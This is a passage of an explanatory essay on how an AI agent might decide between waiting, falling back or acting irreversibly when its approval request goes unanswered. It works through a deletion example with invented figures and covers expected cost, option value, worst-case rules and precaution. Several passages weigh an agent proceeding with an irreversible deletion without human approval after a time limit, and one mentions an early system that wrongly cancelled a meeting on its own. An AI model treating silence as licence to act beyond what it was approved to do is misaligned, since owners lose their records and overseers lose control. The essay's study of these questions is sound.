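# Expected Cost or Tail Risk: How an Agent Should Decide When Its Request for Help Goes Unanswered

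## An unanswered request and an action that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing records, running commands, sending messages and making payments. Some of these actions do damage when they go wrong, so developers often have the agent first send a person a help request, which is a question or a request for approval. If no answer comes, the agent can keep waiting, take a safe fallback (stop in a state with a known, bounded cost), or proceed (take the action without an answer). Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers rules for making this choice, but they conflict.

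Much of the guidance for agents covers when and how to ask for help. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent turns to a person when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or when the cost would exceed its spending limit. On a long task, it pauses, notifies the person by email or Slack, and resumes once approval arrives. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "authority gap" for cases where the next step would create a commitment or a high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved. The agent then gets everything ready, states exactly what it is about to change, and asks. If it cannot resolve the problem itself, it hands the decision to a human operator. Both approaches depend on a person responding, so neither helps when no one answers.

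In practice, what happens next depends on the harness, the program around the model that turns its replies into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists three ways to treat an open approval request: deny it after a time limit, leave it open indefinitely, or leave it open and send one reminder. None of them treats silence as approval. Denial after a time limit is a safe fallback, though Joshi objects that it answers for the person. Of the five harnesses whose behavior Joshi could establish, four waited without limit, but this rests on Joshi's recollection of the tests, with no record to check.

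### Why the choice is hard

The decision is hard because delay is harmful, nobody can reverse a wrong action, and the answer may never come. If any one of these conditions were missing, the problem would nearly disappear. If delay were harmless, the agent would wait. If someone could reverse the action, the agent could act and have it undone if the person objected. If the reply were certain to arrive at five o'clock, the agent could estimate the harm of waiting until then and compare it with the alternatives.

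The harm from delay is easy to overstate. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), when an action needs approval, the software saves its full context, returns a notice with an estimated wait time, and lets the agent work on other tasks until an approval or rejection arrives. Waiting then delays only that action and whatever depends on it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models delay in much the same way, giving each unfinished task a fixed cost per period, with a higher rate for urgent tasks such as a supplier decision that holds up a purchase. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), an early formal treatment of software that hands decisions to people, lets the cost rise until a deadline and then stay flat, as it might once a meeting is over.

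An irreversible harm is a loss that no later action can repair. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give a deleted database record, a submitted regulatory form and a triggered payment as examples. They add that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible action also limits the corrections available afterwards. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to hold back, argues for abstaining in time partly because noticing the mistake later does not help. Irreversibility is separate from size. Deleting the only copy of a lunch menu is irreversible but trivial, while wiping a large database that has a good backup is expensive but repairable. Money spent on waiting cannot be recovered either, but the agent spends it gradually and can stop at any time, whereas a deletion commits it to the whole loss at once.

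Scerri and colleagues assume that the agent cannot be sure when a reply will come, or whether one will come at all, and that after sending an email it may not know if anyone read it. Joshi describes a more extreme case, in which a schedule or an automated trigger starts the agent's work when nobody is there and the request is never answered.

Scerri and colleagues propose planning for silence in advance. Their plan H(5)A gives the human five minutes to answer and then lets the agent decide. A step marked D gains more time but causes some disruption, for instance by postponing a meeting. Their own early system, which acted alone after five minutes without a reply, wrongly cancelled a research group's weekly meeting. Under this approach, the agent has to choose how long to wait and what to do when that time runs out, rather than pick once from a list of three options, and it can revisit the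 choice every hour.

### The deletion example

Suppose an agent asks whether it may delete a set of old records that have no backup, and nobody replies. It can proceed and delete them, or it can take the safe fallback of calling the job off, which leaves the records intact and costs a fixed sum.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $1,000 an hour, with no deadline at which the charge stops |
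| Chance of no reply after *t* hours | (1 + *t*)^−1.5 |
| Mean wait, from the start | 2 hours, so $2,000 |
| Chance that the deletion destroys something needed | 2% |
| Size of the loss if it does | Pareto distribution: minimum $100,000, tail index 1.25, mean $500,000 |
| Expected harm of proceeding | 2% of $500,000, so $10,000 |
| Cost of the safe fallback | $60,000 |

The numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes that whoever replies knows whether the records matter and answers correctly (Wang and colleagues also assume correct answers), so a reply ends the matter at no further cost. It also assumes that silence is no evidence about whether the records matter. That is questionable, since a real person might hesitate because something in the request looks wrong, but it makes the length of the wait independent of the size of the harm.

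At the start, then, the average cost is $2,000 for waiting until an answer comes, $10,000 for proceeding and $60,000 for the fallback. The last two figures stay constant, but the average cost of waiting changes over time in a way that depends on the pattern of reply times.

### How long the silence will last

The reply rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per hour that an answer arrives now, given that none has come so far. It equals the probability density of a reply at time *t* divided by the probability that no reply has come before *t*. In the example it is 1.5/(1 + *t*), which starts at 1.5 per hour. The rate can exceed 1 because it applies to short intervals, and here it means roughly a 2.5% chance of a reply in the first minute. After nine hours of silence it has fallen to 0.15 per hour, or about a 0.25% chance in the next minute.

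The mean remaining wait is the average further wait, given the time already waited. Bradley's *Limiting Behaviour of the Mean Residual Life* gives the standard definition, E(*X* − *t* | *X* > *t*), where *X* is the total duration. In the example, the probability of no reply by time *t* is (1 + *t*)^−1.5. Integrating this over all times after *t* gives 2(1 + *t*)^−0.5, and dividing by the probability of no reply by *t* gives a mean remaining wait of 2(1 + *t*) hours. This is 2 hours at the start, 4 hours after one hour of silence, and 20 hours after nine.

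Both quantities are useful because, as Muth remarked in 1977 (cited by Bradley), the hazard rate depends only on the present instant, while the mean remaining duration depends on the whole future. An agent deciding whether to wait ten more minutes needs the reply rate, but one deciding whether to wait until somebody answers, however long that takes, needs the mean remaining wait.

Memoryless replies, by contrast, follow an exponential distribution. Someone who checks the inbox at random moments, at the same average rate however long the request has waited, would reply this way. The reply rate and the mean remaining wait are then constant. If the mean is 2 hours, the rate is 0.5 per hour and the average further wait is 2 hours, whether ten minutes or ten days have passed. Many models assume this. In Wang and colleagues' model, the person is available in each period with a fixed, independent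 probability, which produces the same pattern in discrete steps for a single outstanding question. Scerri and colleagues use "Markovian" response times in one of their worked cases.

| Hours of silence | Chance of getting this far, example | Chance of getting this far, memoryless | Reply rate per hour, example | Mean remaining wait, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 2 hours |
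| 1 | 35% | 61% | 0.75 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 8.9% | 13.5% | 0.3 | 10 hours |
| 9 | 3.2% | 1.1% | 0.15 | 20 hours |
| 24 | 0.8% | 0.0006% | 0.06 | 50 hours |

Both patterns have a mean wait of 2 hours. The person in the example is quicker in the first few hours, with half of the replies arriving within 35 minutes, against 83 minutes for the memoryless person. But a full day of silence is much more likely in the example, at 1 in 125, compared with 6 in a million for memoryless replies. *Agent-First Tool API* has the software return an estimated wait time. Such an estimate would stay correct indefinitely if replies were memoryless, but in the example it would be too low by a factor of 25 after a day of silence.

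Silence is evidence about who or what the agent has asked, even though waiting does not slow the person down. Suppose each person's replies are memoryless, so the chance of a reply in the next hour does not depend on how long the agent has already waited. Some people reply quickly and others very slowly, and the agent does not know which kind it has asked. Each hour of silence makes the slow kind more likely. If the rates across people follow a gamma distribution (a standard bell-like but lopsided curve for positive quantities) with shape 1.5 and mean 1.5 per hour, the chance of no reply after *t* hours is exactly (1 + *t*)^−1.5.

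Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, use email as an illustration. After a few days without a response, they write, one is likely to take very long, if it ever comes. They expect the outlook to improve at first, because most people answer promptly, and to worsen only later, whereas the reply rate in the example falls from the first minute.

### How large the loss could be

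As a working description, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare so slowly that they dominate averages. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* that the literature has no single definition. Some definitions require infinite variance, others a tail that decays more slowly than the exponential, and others a falling hazard rate. The paper uses the falling hazard rate, with the exponential as the dividing line. The example's reply times follow a Lomax distribution, a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, which is heavy-tailed by this test. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018) describes downtime with the same distribution, and uses the average over the cases that outlast a given time to help choose how long to wait.

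Some distributions are heavy-tailed under one definition but not under another. Nair and colleagues show that a mixture of a few exponential distributions has a falling hazard rate but a light tail, because the mean remaining wait never exceeds that of the slowest component. The choice of definition does not matter for the example, since its reply times and losses are heavy-tailed under all the usual ones.

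The tail index sets how fast a Pareto-type tail falls. In the example, if the deletion destroys something needed, the chance that the loss exceeds *x* dollars is (100,000/*x*)^1.25, so each tenfold rise in *x* divides the chance by about 18. The loss exceeds $1 million in 5.6% of these cases, $10 million in 0.32% and $100 million in 0.018%, and it has no upper limit. The median loss is about $174,000, and 87% of losses are smaller than the mean of $500,000.

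About 32% of that average comes from losses above $10 million, which are one in every 316 losses. So roughly $3,200 of the $10,000 expected harm comes from outcomes that happen in about one deletion out of 16,000. An agent or a company could run thousands of such deletions without seeing such a loss.

For a Pareto distribution, the *n*th moment is infinite whenever the tail index is *n* or less (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). The example's reply times have an index of 1.5 and its harms an index of 1.25, so both distributions have a finite mean and an infinite variance. At an index of 1 or below, the mean is also infinite, and Chen and Wang list real losses, including cyber losses, with estimated indices in that range. The example's index for harms is not far above that range.

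### Known odds and doubtful odds

So far, the agent has known its probabilities. It knows that there is a 2% chance the records matter, and it knows the distribution that the loss would be drawn from. This kind of uncertainty is called risk, and a gambler with fair dice faces it too. A real agent would also have plenty of model uncertainty, which is doubt about the probabilities themselves.

Suppose the 2% estimate comes from fifty earlier deletions, one of which went wrong. A true rate of 0.5% or 8% would also be consistent with that record, and the expected harm would then be $2,500 or $40,000. Suppose also that the tail index is 1.1 instead of 1.25, a difference no one could detect from fifty deletions with one loss. The mean loss then rises from $500,000 to $1.1 million. With the 8% rate as well, the expected harm is $88,000, which is more than the fallback costs, even though the records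 are the same.

An agent can turn its uncertainty back into risk by assigning weights to its candidate models and averaging over them. This happened above, when averaging over people with different memoryless reply times produced a single curve. The rules differ in large part on whether the agent is justified in assigning those weights.

The expected-cost rule chooses the option with the lowest probability-weighted average cost. The worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A rule based on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) chooses the option with the lowest average cost over the worst share of outcomes, here the worst 1%. A pessimistic agent judges each option by the worst model of the world that it still finds plausible.

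The expected-cost rule and CVaR both start from a single set of probabilities. The expected-cost rule weights a rare disaster by its probability, while CVaR focuses on the bad end of the distribution. Neither protects against a wrong distribution. The pessimistic agent does, though it may still use plain averages within the model it chooses. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so mistaken ones cannot affect it, but it needs a complete list of possible outcomes.

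## The case for acting on expected cost

The main argument for the expected-cost rule does not depend on repetition, so it applies to an agent that will delete a particular set of records only once. An average can look like a poor guide in that case, because the expected harm of proceeding is $10,000 but the actual harm will never be that amount. The deletion will most likely cost nothing, and if it goes wrong it will cost at least $100,000. But John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions already chooses as if by comparing averages, even in a one-time choice.

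### Four conditions on preferences

A gamble here is any option whose outcomes have known probabilities. Completeness means the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it considers some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome.

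In the deletion example, the proof starts with a best and a worst outcome. The best is an immediate answer, which costs nothing. The worst is set at a loss of $100 million, because the simple proof needs an upper limit on losses and the example has none. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good to the agent as a gamble with some chance of the worst outcome and otherwise the best. That chance is the outcome's score. For example, if the agent does not care whether it pays $60,000 for the safe fallback or runs a 0.06% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise pays nothing, the fallback's score is 0.06%. By independence, replacing every outcome of an option with its matching gamble makes the option neither better nor worse. Each option then reduces to one gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the worst is the probability-weighted average of the scores.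 The agent wants that chance as low as possible, so it picks the option with the lowest average score.

The proof doesn't require the score to be proportional to the money lost. Suppose the owner of the records counts every dollar of a loss beyond the first million as two dollars. The expected harm of proceeding then rises from $10,000 to about $14,500, and the agent becomes more cautious while still comparing averages. So some of the unease about averages is a reason to change the score. Plain dollars are a fair score when the losses are small compared with what the owner has, and the calculations below use them.

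The case for expected cost depends mostly on independence. Suppose two plans both wait 14 hours for an answer, and if none comes, one proceeds and the other takes the safe fallback. If the person answers in time, the plans are identical, so the agent should choose the one that is better when no answer comes. It is hard to see why replies that could have arrived but didn't should change that choice.

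The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, which ranks options by their average score, as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (how to choose means to given ends). It also lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that nobody can rank against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The rival rules for the unanswered request each give up one of the theory's conditions. The worst-case rule breaks continuity, because under it no saving justifies even the smallest chance of the worst outcome. CVaR and the pessimistic agent both break independence. Breaking a condition doesn't refute these rules, but their defenders need to explain why the condition should go.

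### When to stop waiting

Let *c* be the hourly cost of waiting and *H* the expected harm of proceeding. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance of no reply by time *t* and *h*(*t*) the reply rate. The agent plans to wait until time *T* and then, if there is still no answer, to proceed. It pays for an hour of waiting only if the request is still open in that hour, and it bears the harm only if the request is still open at *T*. The average cost of the plan is therefore

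*C*(*T*) = *c* ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) d*t* + *S*(*T*) × *H*

Suppose the agent extends its planned wait from *T* by a short interval d*t*. With probability *S*(*T*), the request is still open at *T*. The extension then costs *c* d*t* and has a chance *h*(*T*) d*t* of bringing an answer, which saves *H*. *S*(*T*) multiplies both the cost and the saving, so it cancels. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as *h*(*T*) × *H* is greater than *c*, and the expected cost is lowest where the reply rate times the expected harm equals the hourly cost of waiting.

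In the example, each extra minute of waiting costs about $17. At the start, that minute brings a 2.5% chance of avoiding a $10,000 expected harm, so it is worth about $250. After nine hours of silence, an extra minute is worth $25, and after 24 hours only $10. The cost and benefit of waiting are equal when 1.5/(1 + *T*) × $10,000 = $1,000, where *T* is the hours of silence, which gives *T* = 14.

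| Longest wait before proceeding | Chance of acting without an answer | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10,000 |
| 1 hour | 35% | $4,121 |
| 4 hours | 8.9% | $2,000 |
| 9 hours | 3.2% | $1,684 |
| 14 hours | 1.7% | $1,656 |
| 24 hours | 0.8% | $1,680 |
| 48 hours | 0.3% | $1,743 |
| No limit | 0% | $2,000 |

Waiting accounts for $1,484 of the $1,656 and harm for the other $172. Under this plan, about one request in 2,900 ends in the destruction of something needed. Any limit between nine and 24 hours costs at most $30 more than the best one, so the agent doesn't need to know the reply rate precisely.

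Proceeding after 14 hours saves an average of only $344 per request compared with waiting without limit, and all of the saving comes from the 1.7% of requests still open at that point. For those, the remaining wait averages 30 hours and costs $30,000, while proceeding costs $10,000. Saving $20,000 on 1.7% of requests works out to about $344 per request.

If the reply rate only falls over time, there is a single point at which the agent should stop waiting and proceed. While the rate is above *c*/*H*, which is 0.1 per hour here, waiting another minute lowers the expected cost. Once the rate drops below that level, it stays there, so any further waiting raises the expected cost. If the rate starts below that level, the agent should proceed at once. In the example, this would happen only if waiting cost more than $15,000 an hour.

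If replies are memoryless with the same mean of 2 hours, each additional hour of waiting costs $1,000 and is worth about $5,000, no matter how long the agent has already waited, so it never stops waiting. After 14 hours of silence, the two reply patterns therefore call for opposite actions, and an agent that plans with only the average can't tell which pattern applies.

When the reply rate can rise, the rule about balancing the two sides can fail, and the agent has to compare whole plans. Suppose the agent sends its request at night, the person sleeps for eight hours, and only then do replies start to follow the example's pattern. A rule that looks only at the next minute would have the agent delete the records immediately, because the reply rate starts at zero. But waiting through the night costs $8,000 and the plan that starts in the morning costs $1,656, for a total of $9,656, which is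 less than the $10,000 cost of deleting at once. If the person sleeps for nine hours, the total is $10,656, and deleting at once is better.

Using the mean remaining wait as the signal to act is also a mistake. After four hours of silence the mean remaining wait is 10 hours, so waiting until somebody answers would cost $10,000 on average, the same as proceeding. But an agent that acted then would be ten hours early, because it could still wait a while longer and proceed if nobody answers, which has a lower expected cost than either acting immediately or waiting without limit.

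The safe fallback fits into the same formula. When time runs out, the agent proceeds or falls back, whichever is cheaper, so *H* is in effect the smaller of the two costs. In the example, proceeding is cheaper. Under the more pessimistic estimates, which put the expected harm at $88,000, the $60,000 fallback is cheaper, so *H* becomes $60,000 and the agent waits 89 hours before calling off the job. All of this assumes that the average harm is finite and that the agent's estimate of it is roughly right.

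### The value of keeping the option open

Critics often complain that expected-value calculations treat a deletion with no backup like any other expense, and careless calculations do. A careless agent compares the $10,000 cost of deleting now with the $60,000 cost of never deleting, and so chooses to delete.

This comparison omits the value of being able to decide later, which environmental economists worked out in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will in important cases lower its net benefits, so an efficient policy restricts it somewhat. Claude Henry published on the same effect that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that somebody can develop now,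 develop later or preserve. Development is permanent, and its future benefits become known only at the start of the second period. The decision-maker can choose now using the average of the possible future benefits, or wait and choose once the benefits are known. Waiting gives an average future benefit at least as high, because the decision-maker can still pick the course that looked better at first. The difference between the two averages is the option value. It is measured in money and doesn't depend on any aversion to risk.

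The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example. A forest left standing yields 320 in total if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not, while clearing it later yields 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest for good is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, and clearing it only if it proves not to be valuable, is worth 230. The extra 40 comes entirely from being able to use what one learns, and the rule is still to compare expected values.

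In the deletion example, the agent that counts on learning something from the reply pays $1,656 on average, against $10,000 for the careless one, so the option to wait is worth $8,344. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how to correct the careless comparison without discarding it. Deleting now looks $50,000 better than never deleting, but an agent that waits can still delete an hour later, and that possibility alone is worth nearly $50,000. Learning from the reply adds the $8,344. Acting now is right only if its apparent advantage exceeds the sum of these two values, and $50,000 is less than $58,344. After 14 hours of silence, further waiting adds nothing, so the apparent advantage of acting equals the value of waiting and the agent may act.

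Traeger separates the value of learning from the value of mere postponement because economists had confused two measures of option value. Fisher had claimed the environmental measure was equivalent to the one Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found that his proof was flawed because the investment measure also includes a value of postponement unrelated to new information. Both measures give the same value for the deletion, because the agent gains nothing from delay except a chance of an answer.

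Option value does not always favor waiting. If nobody will ever answer, delay teaches the agent nothing and has only downsides. The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. That assumption fits a person's reply, but it fits less well when the agent could learn by acting, for instance by deleting a small batch of records and checking whether anything breaks. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD's example is climate policy, where postponement avoids sinking money into controls that may prove unnecessary but lets warming continue. An agent that waits for permission to shut down a leaking server is in the same position. The expected-cost rule counts the damage from both acting and waiting, so it does not treat inaction as safe by default.

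The size of the option value varies widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. In the deletion example, it cuts the expected cost by more than 80%, mainly because most replies come quickly.

### A model with a deadline and an imperfect person

Scerri and colleagues work with a more general version of the same calculation. To find the value of their plan H(5)A, in which the agent decides after five minutes without a reply, they need the quality of the person's decision, the quality of the agent's decision, the distribution of the person's response time, and the cost of waiting up to any given moment. With a general time limit *T*, the expected utility is

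∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) × [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected qualities of the person's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) is the waiting cost up to *t*. The quality terms can also change over time, as when the agent learns more while it waits. If the person's quality is zero, the agent's is −$10,000 and waiting costs $1,000 an hour, this is the formula for *C*(*T*) with the sign reversed.

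The general version allows for a person who makes mistakes, so the value of an answer depends on how much better the person's decisions are than the agent's. If the person's errors cost $4,000 on average, an answer saves only $6,000, and the best time limit in the deletion example falls from 14 hours to 8.

A deadline can reverse the result in the deletion example. Suppose the $1,000 charge stops after 24 hours. Waiting without limit then costs $1,600 on average, which is less than the $1,656 for proceeding after 14 hours, so the agent should never delete the records without an answer. The result reverses for any deadline earlier than about 33 hours. An agent that knows the hourly cost and the reply rate but ignores when the charge ends will get this wrong.

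Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of leaving it with the person exceeds the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own. They also find that a single handover can be the best plan for a team of agents. In the memoryless case above, where the chance of a reply stays constant and the waiting cost doesn't accelerate, the agent should wait indefinitely, even if the total cost could become large, because the expected future cost is the same at every moment. When the agent should take over, the best time to do so depends on the balance between the reply rate and the hourly cost.

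A switching point can come from rising waiting costs as well as from a falling reply rate. The model for Electric Elves, a meeting system, assumed a constant reply rate but exponentially growing waiting costs, since people in a meeting get more annoyed the longer they wait. It predicted that most good strategies would end with the agent deciding for itself.

Scerri and colleagues also had estimates of how long people took to answer, which averaged five minutes at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days for a question about whether someone would give a talk. If reply times are memoryless, an agent that acts alone after five minutes without an answer would do so for 37% of the workstation requests, 92% of those on the handheld, and 99.8% of those about talks. They calculated that this five-minute rule does well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the person's,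 and very badly when the person's are ten times better.

In their model with accelerating costs, gaining more time, for example by postponing a meeting, is most valuable when the chance of a reply is intermediate, because extra time doesn't help if the person never answers or would have answered quickly anyway. Suppose someone could suspend the hourly charge in the deletion example for one day. After 14 hours of silence, there is a 76% chance that an answer would arrive during that day, so the agent should pay up to about $7,600 for the pause rather than proceed.

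Scerri and colleagues implemented the model as a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty, which chooses the best action for each combination of time and situation. They also let users forbid or require particular actions regardless of the expected-utility calculation, partly on the grounds that some settings need such constraints because mistakes there have serious consequences.

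### Several agents and one busy person

Wang and colleagues apply expected cost to a case where one person supervises several agents, each missing a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period an agent can search the records for the missing fact, do the parts of its job that don't need it, or send a question. The expected cost includes delay, each search, each question sent (because it interrupts the person), and each answer (because it takes the person's time). An agent that finds the fact itself can withdraw its question.

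For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. While its question is open and the person is away, the agent should keep searching as long as

*q* × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the next search succeeds, *η* the cost of an answer, *w* the cost of a period's delay, *a* the chance that the person is available in any period, and *c* the cost of a search. The left side is the chance of settling the matter times what that would save, as in the deletion example. Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact at all, so *q* falls and there is a single point at which the agent stops searching. In one of their examples, that point comes after five failures. The agent should ask later when interrupting the person costs more. If each period's delay costs 1, it asks at once when an interruption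 costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it costs 3, and after six when it costs 60.

Counterintuitively, it can be better for an agent with other work to do to ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for an answer, whereas a search would take time away from the work. In one worked case, one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. In another, letting agents withdraw their questions lowers the average total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, and the person answers more often. So a low number of questions is not a reliable sign that agents are using the person's attention well.

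By the same reasoning, if useful work elsewhere cuts the cost of delay in the deletion example from $1,000 to $250 an hour, the agent should wait 59 hours before proceeding instead of 14.

When several questions compete for one person, Wang and colleagues show that no score based on each task alone can always order them correctly. In their example, an urgent task whose answer is probably in the records should go first when there is one other task. If a third task arrives whose answer only the person has, the less urgent of the original two should go first, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its answer unaided and leave the person free. Their policy solves every pair of tasks exactly and adds up how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower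 than that of three simple rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with language-model agents that handled purchases. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less than a version that ignored competition for the person's attention. That figure comes from ten sets of tasks and has a standard deviation of 27.2%, though a calculation from their model gave a similar saving of 9.4%. The agents made no mistakes in any step, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their design of the documents.

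For an unanswered request, the model's assumptions matter more than the savings. Because the person's availability never changes, the expected wait is always 1/*a* periods, and the agent has no reason to give up on the person. It couldn't act alone if it did, since it never proceeds on a guess. Successful searches are also always correct, so the model includes no wrong actions and no irreversible harm.

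Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They suggest adding an option to proceed on a guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong, which would suit repairable mistakes. A deletion without a backup would need a term for the permanent loss, like *H* in the formula above. They also note that people tend to check in for a session, answer several questions and then disappear, and that their policy takes the person's availability as known. Underestimating availability by 0.2 raised the policy's cost to as much as about 10% above the lowest possible. They propose a controller that updates its estimates as it goes. Each period of silence would lower its estimate of the person's availability and so lengthen its expected wait, as in the deletion example, and the agent would eventually have a reason to stop waiting.

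## The case for guarding against the worst case

An agent that compares options by their average harm needs to estimate that harm, and sometimes no good estimate is available. Two rules from around 1950 avoid this problem because they use no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, the worst-case rule, and Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists both among four criteria for "decision under ignorance", which means choosing without probabilities. The other two are Laplace's, which treats every possibility as equally likely, and Hurwicz's, which weighs an option's best outcome against its worst.

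Laplace's criterion is less neutral than it looks. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, objects that someone who knows nothing about the odds has no more reason to think them equal than to think them anything else. In the deletion example, if the agent considers only whether the records matter or not, the criterion puts the chance of harm at 50%. If it instead distinguishes no loss, a small loss and a large loss, the chance rises to two thirds, though the agent has learned nothing new.

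To state the other two rules, let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the cost of option *a* in state *s*. A state settles everything the agent doesn't know, which here means how much the deletion would destroy and when the answer will arrive. Wald's rule chooses the option with the smallest worst cost, where

worst cost of *a* = maxₛ *L*(*a*, *s*)

Savage's rule looks at regret, which is how much more an option costs than the cheapest option in the same state. If *M*(*s*) is the lowest cost available in state *s*, the rule chooses the option with the smallest worst regret, where

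worst regret of *a* = maxₛ [*L*(*a*, *s*) − *M*(*s*)]

Both rules need a worst outcome, and the example doesn't have one yet. Suppose the deletion can destroy at most $20 million and an answer takes at most 30 days. Waiting that long costs $720,000.

| Option | Worst cost | Worst regret | State that produces the worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 | The loss is the largest possible, and an answer was about to arrive |
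| Keep waiting | $720,000 | $720,000 | Nobody needed the records, and the answer takes 30 days |
| Safe fallback | $60,000 | $60,000 | Nobody needed the records |

The two columns match because each option can reach its worst cost in a state where another option would have cost nothing. Under both rules, the agent takes the fallback immediately. Waiting even one minute first would add $17 to the worst cost, although that minute has a 2.5% chance of saving the whole $60,000.

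The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the person has left the company, so no answer can come, and deleting the records can destroy at most $110,000. Under the worst-case rule the agent still falls back, because falling back costs only $60,000. Under the regret rule it deletes the records, because proceeding costs at most $50,000 more than falling back, while falling back can cost $60,000 more than proceeding. If the person returns, an immediate answer becomes possible, the worst regret of proceeding rises to $110,000, and under this rule the agent now falls back. It doesn't choose to wait, yet the option of waiting reverses its choice between the other two, a defect the worst-case rule doesn't have.

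### Reasons to leave probabilities out

The main reason to guard against the worst case is that the probabilities may be worthless. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risk, where the odds can be measured, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein gives several sources of uncertainty, such as a one-time event or a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

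Savage himself became a leading authority for the opposing view, shared by Milton Friedman, that people's choices always reveal probabilities and so uncertainty in Knight's sense doesn't exist. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and that the dogs still face uncertainty. Similarly, an agent can always produce a figure like 2% when its developers ask for one, but that doesn't make the figure a good basis for deleting the records.

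Defenders also argue that some losses cannot be compensated for. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two meanings of the word. One is the loss of option value, which the expected-cost rule already counts. The other is a loss that differs in kind from ordinary costs, or is even unique. When costs are averaged, savings on thousands of other jobs can make up for one destroyed archive, and that trade looks wrong if nothing can replace the archive. Someone who favors expected cost can respond by giving the loss a higher score, as the owner in the previous section did for dollars beyond the first million. The worst-case rule goes further and never allows the trade.

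The remaining reason to guard against the worst case is that somebody has to explain the decision to the people it harms. An owner whose records are gone may reasonably reject an estimate that nobody could check. Buchak (2019) makes this concern more precise in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, arguing that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should take a risk only if every reasonable person would take it.

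But Buchak's principle doesn't lead to the worst-case rule, because it gives worse outcomes extra weight while still counting the better ones. In one of her illustrations, the best share *p* of the outcomes gets a weight of *p*² instead of *p*, so the best half gets only a quarter of the weight. With the example's original distributions, which have no upper limit, this raises the cost of waiting from $2,000 to $3,500 and the cost of proceeding from $10,000 to almost $20,000. Both are still well below $60,000. A more cautious weighting would raise them further, but Buchak thinks a weighting can be too cautious to be reasonable.

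### Precaution for catastrophes only

In public policy, the same concern appears as the precautionary principle. Buchak separates a weak form, in which scientific uncertainty does not excuse failing to take precautions, from a strong form, in which uncertainty about a serious harm is itself a reason to take them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the principle's appeal to cases where people ignored early warnings and avoidable damage followed. The strong form has few limits, and critics call it vague and poorly justified. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) describes growing support for the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 version, which covers only catastrophes.

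Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing the principles of a just society, without knowing their own place in it, would choose by the worst outcome. As Sunstein summarizes them, maximin is reasonable when three things are true:

- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little for anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
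- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

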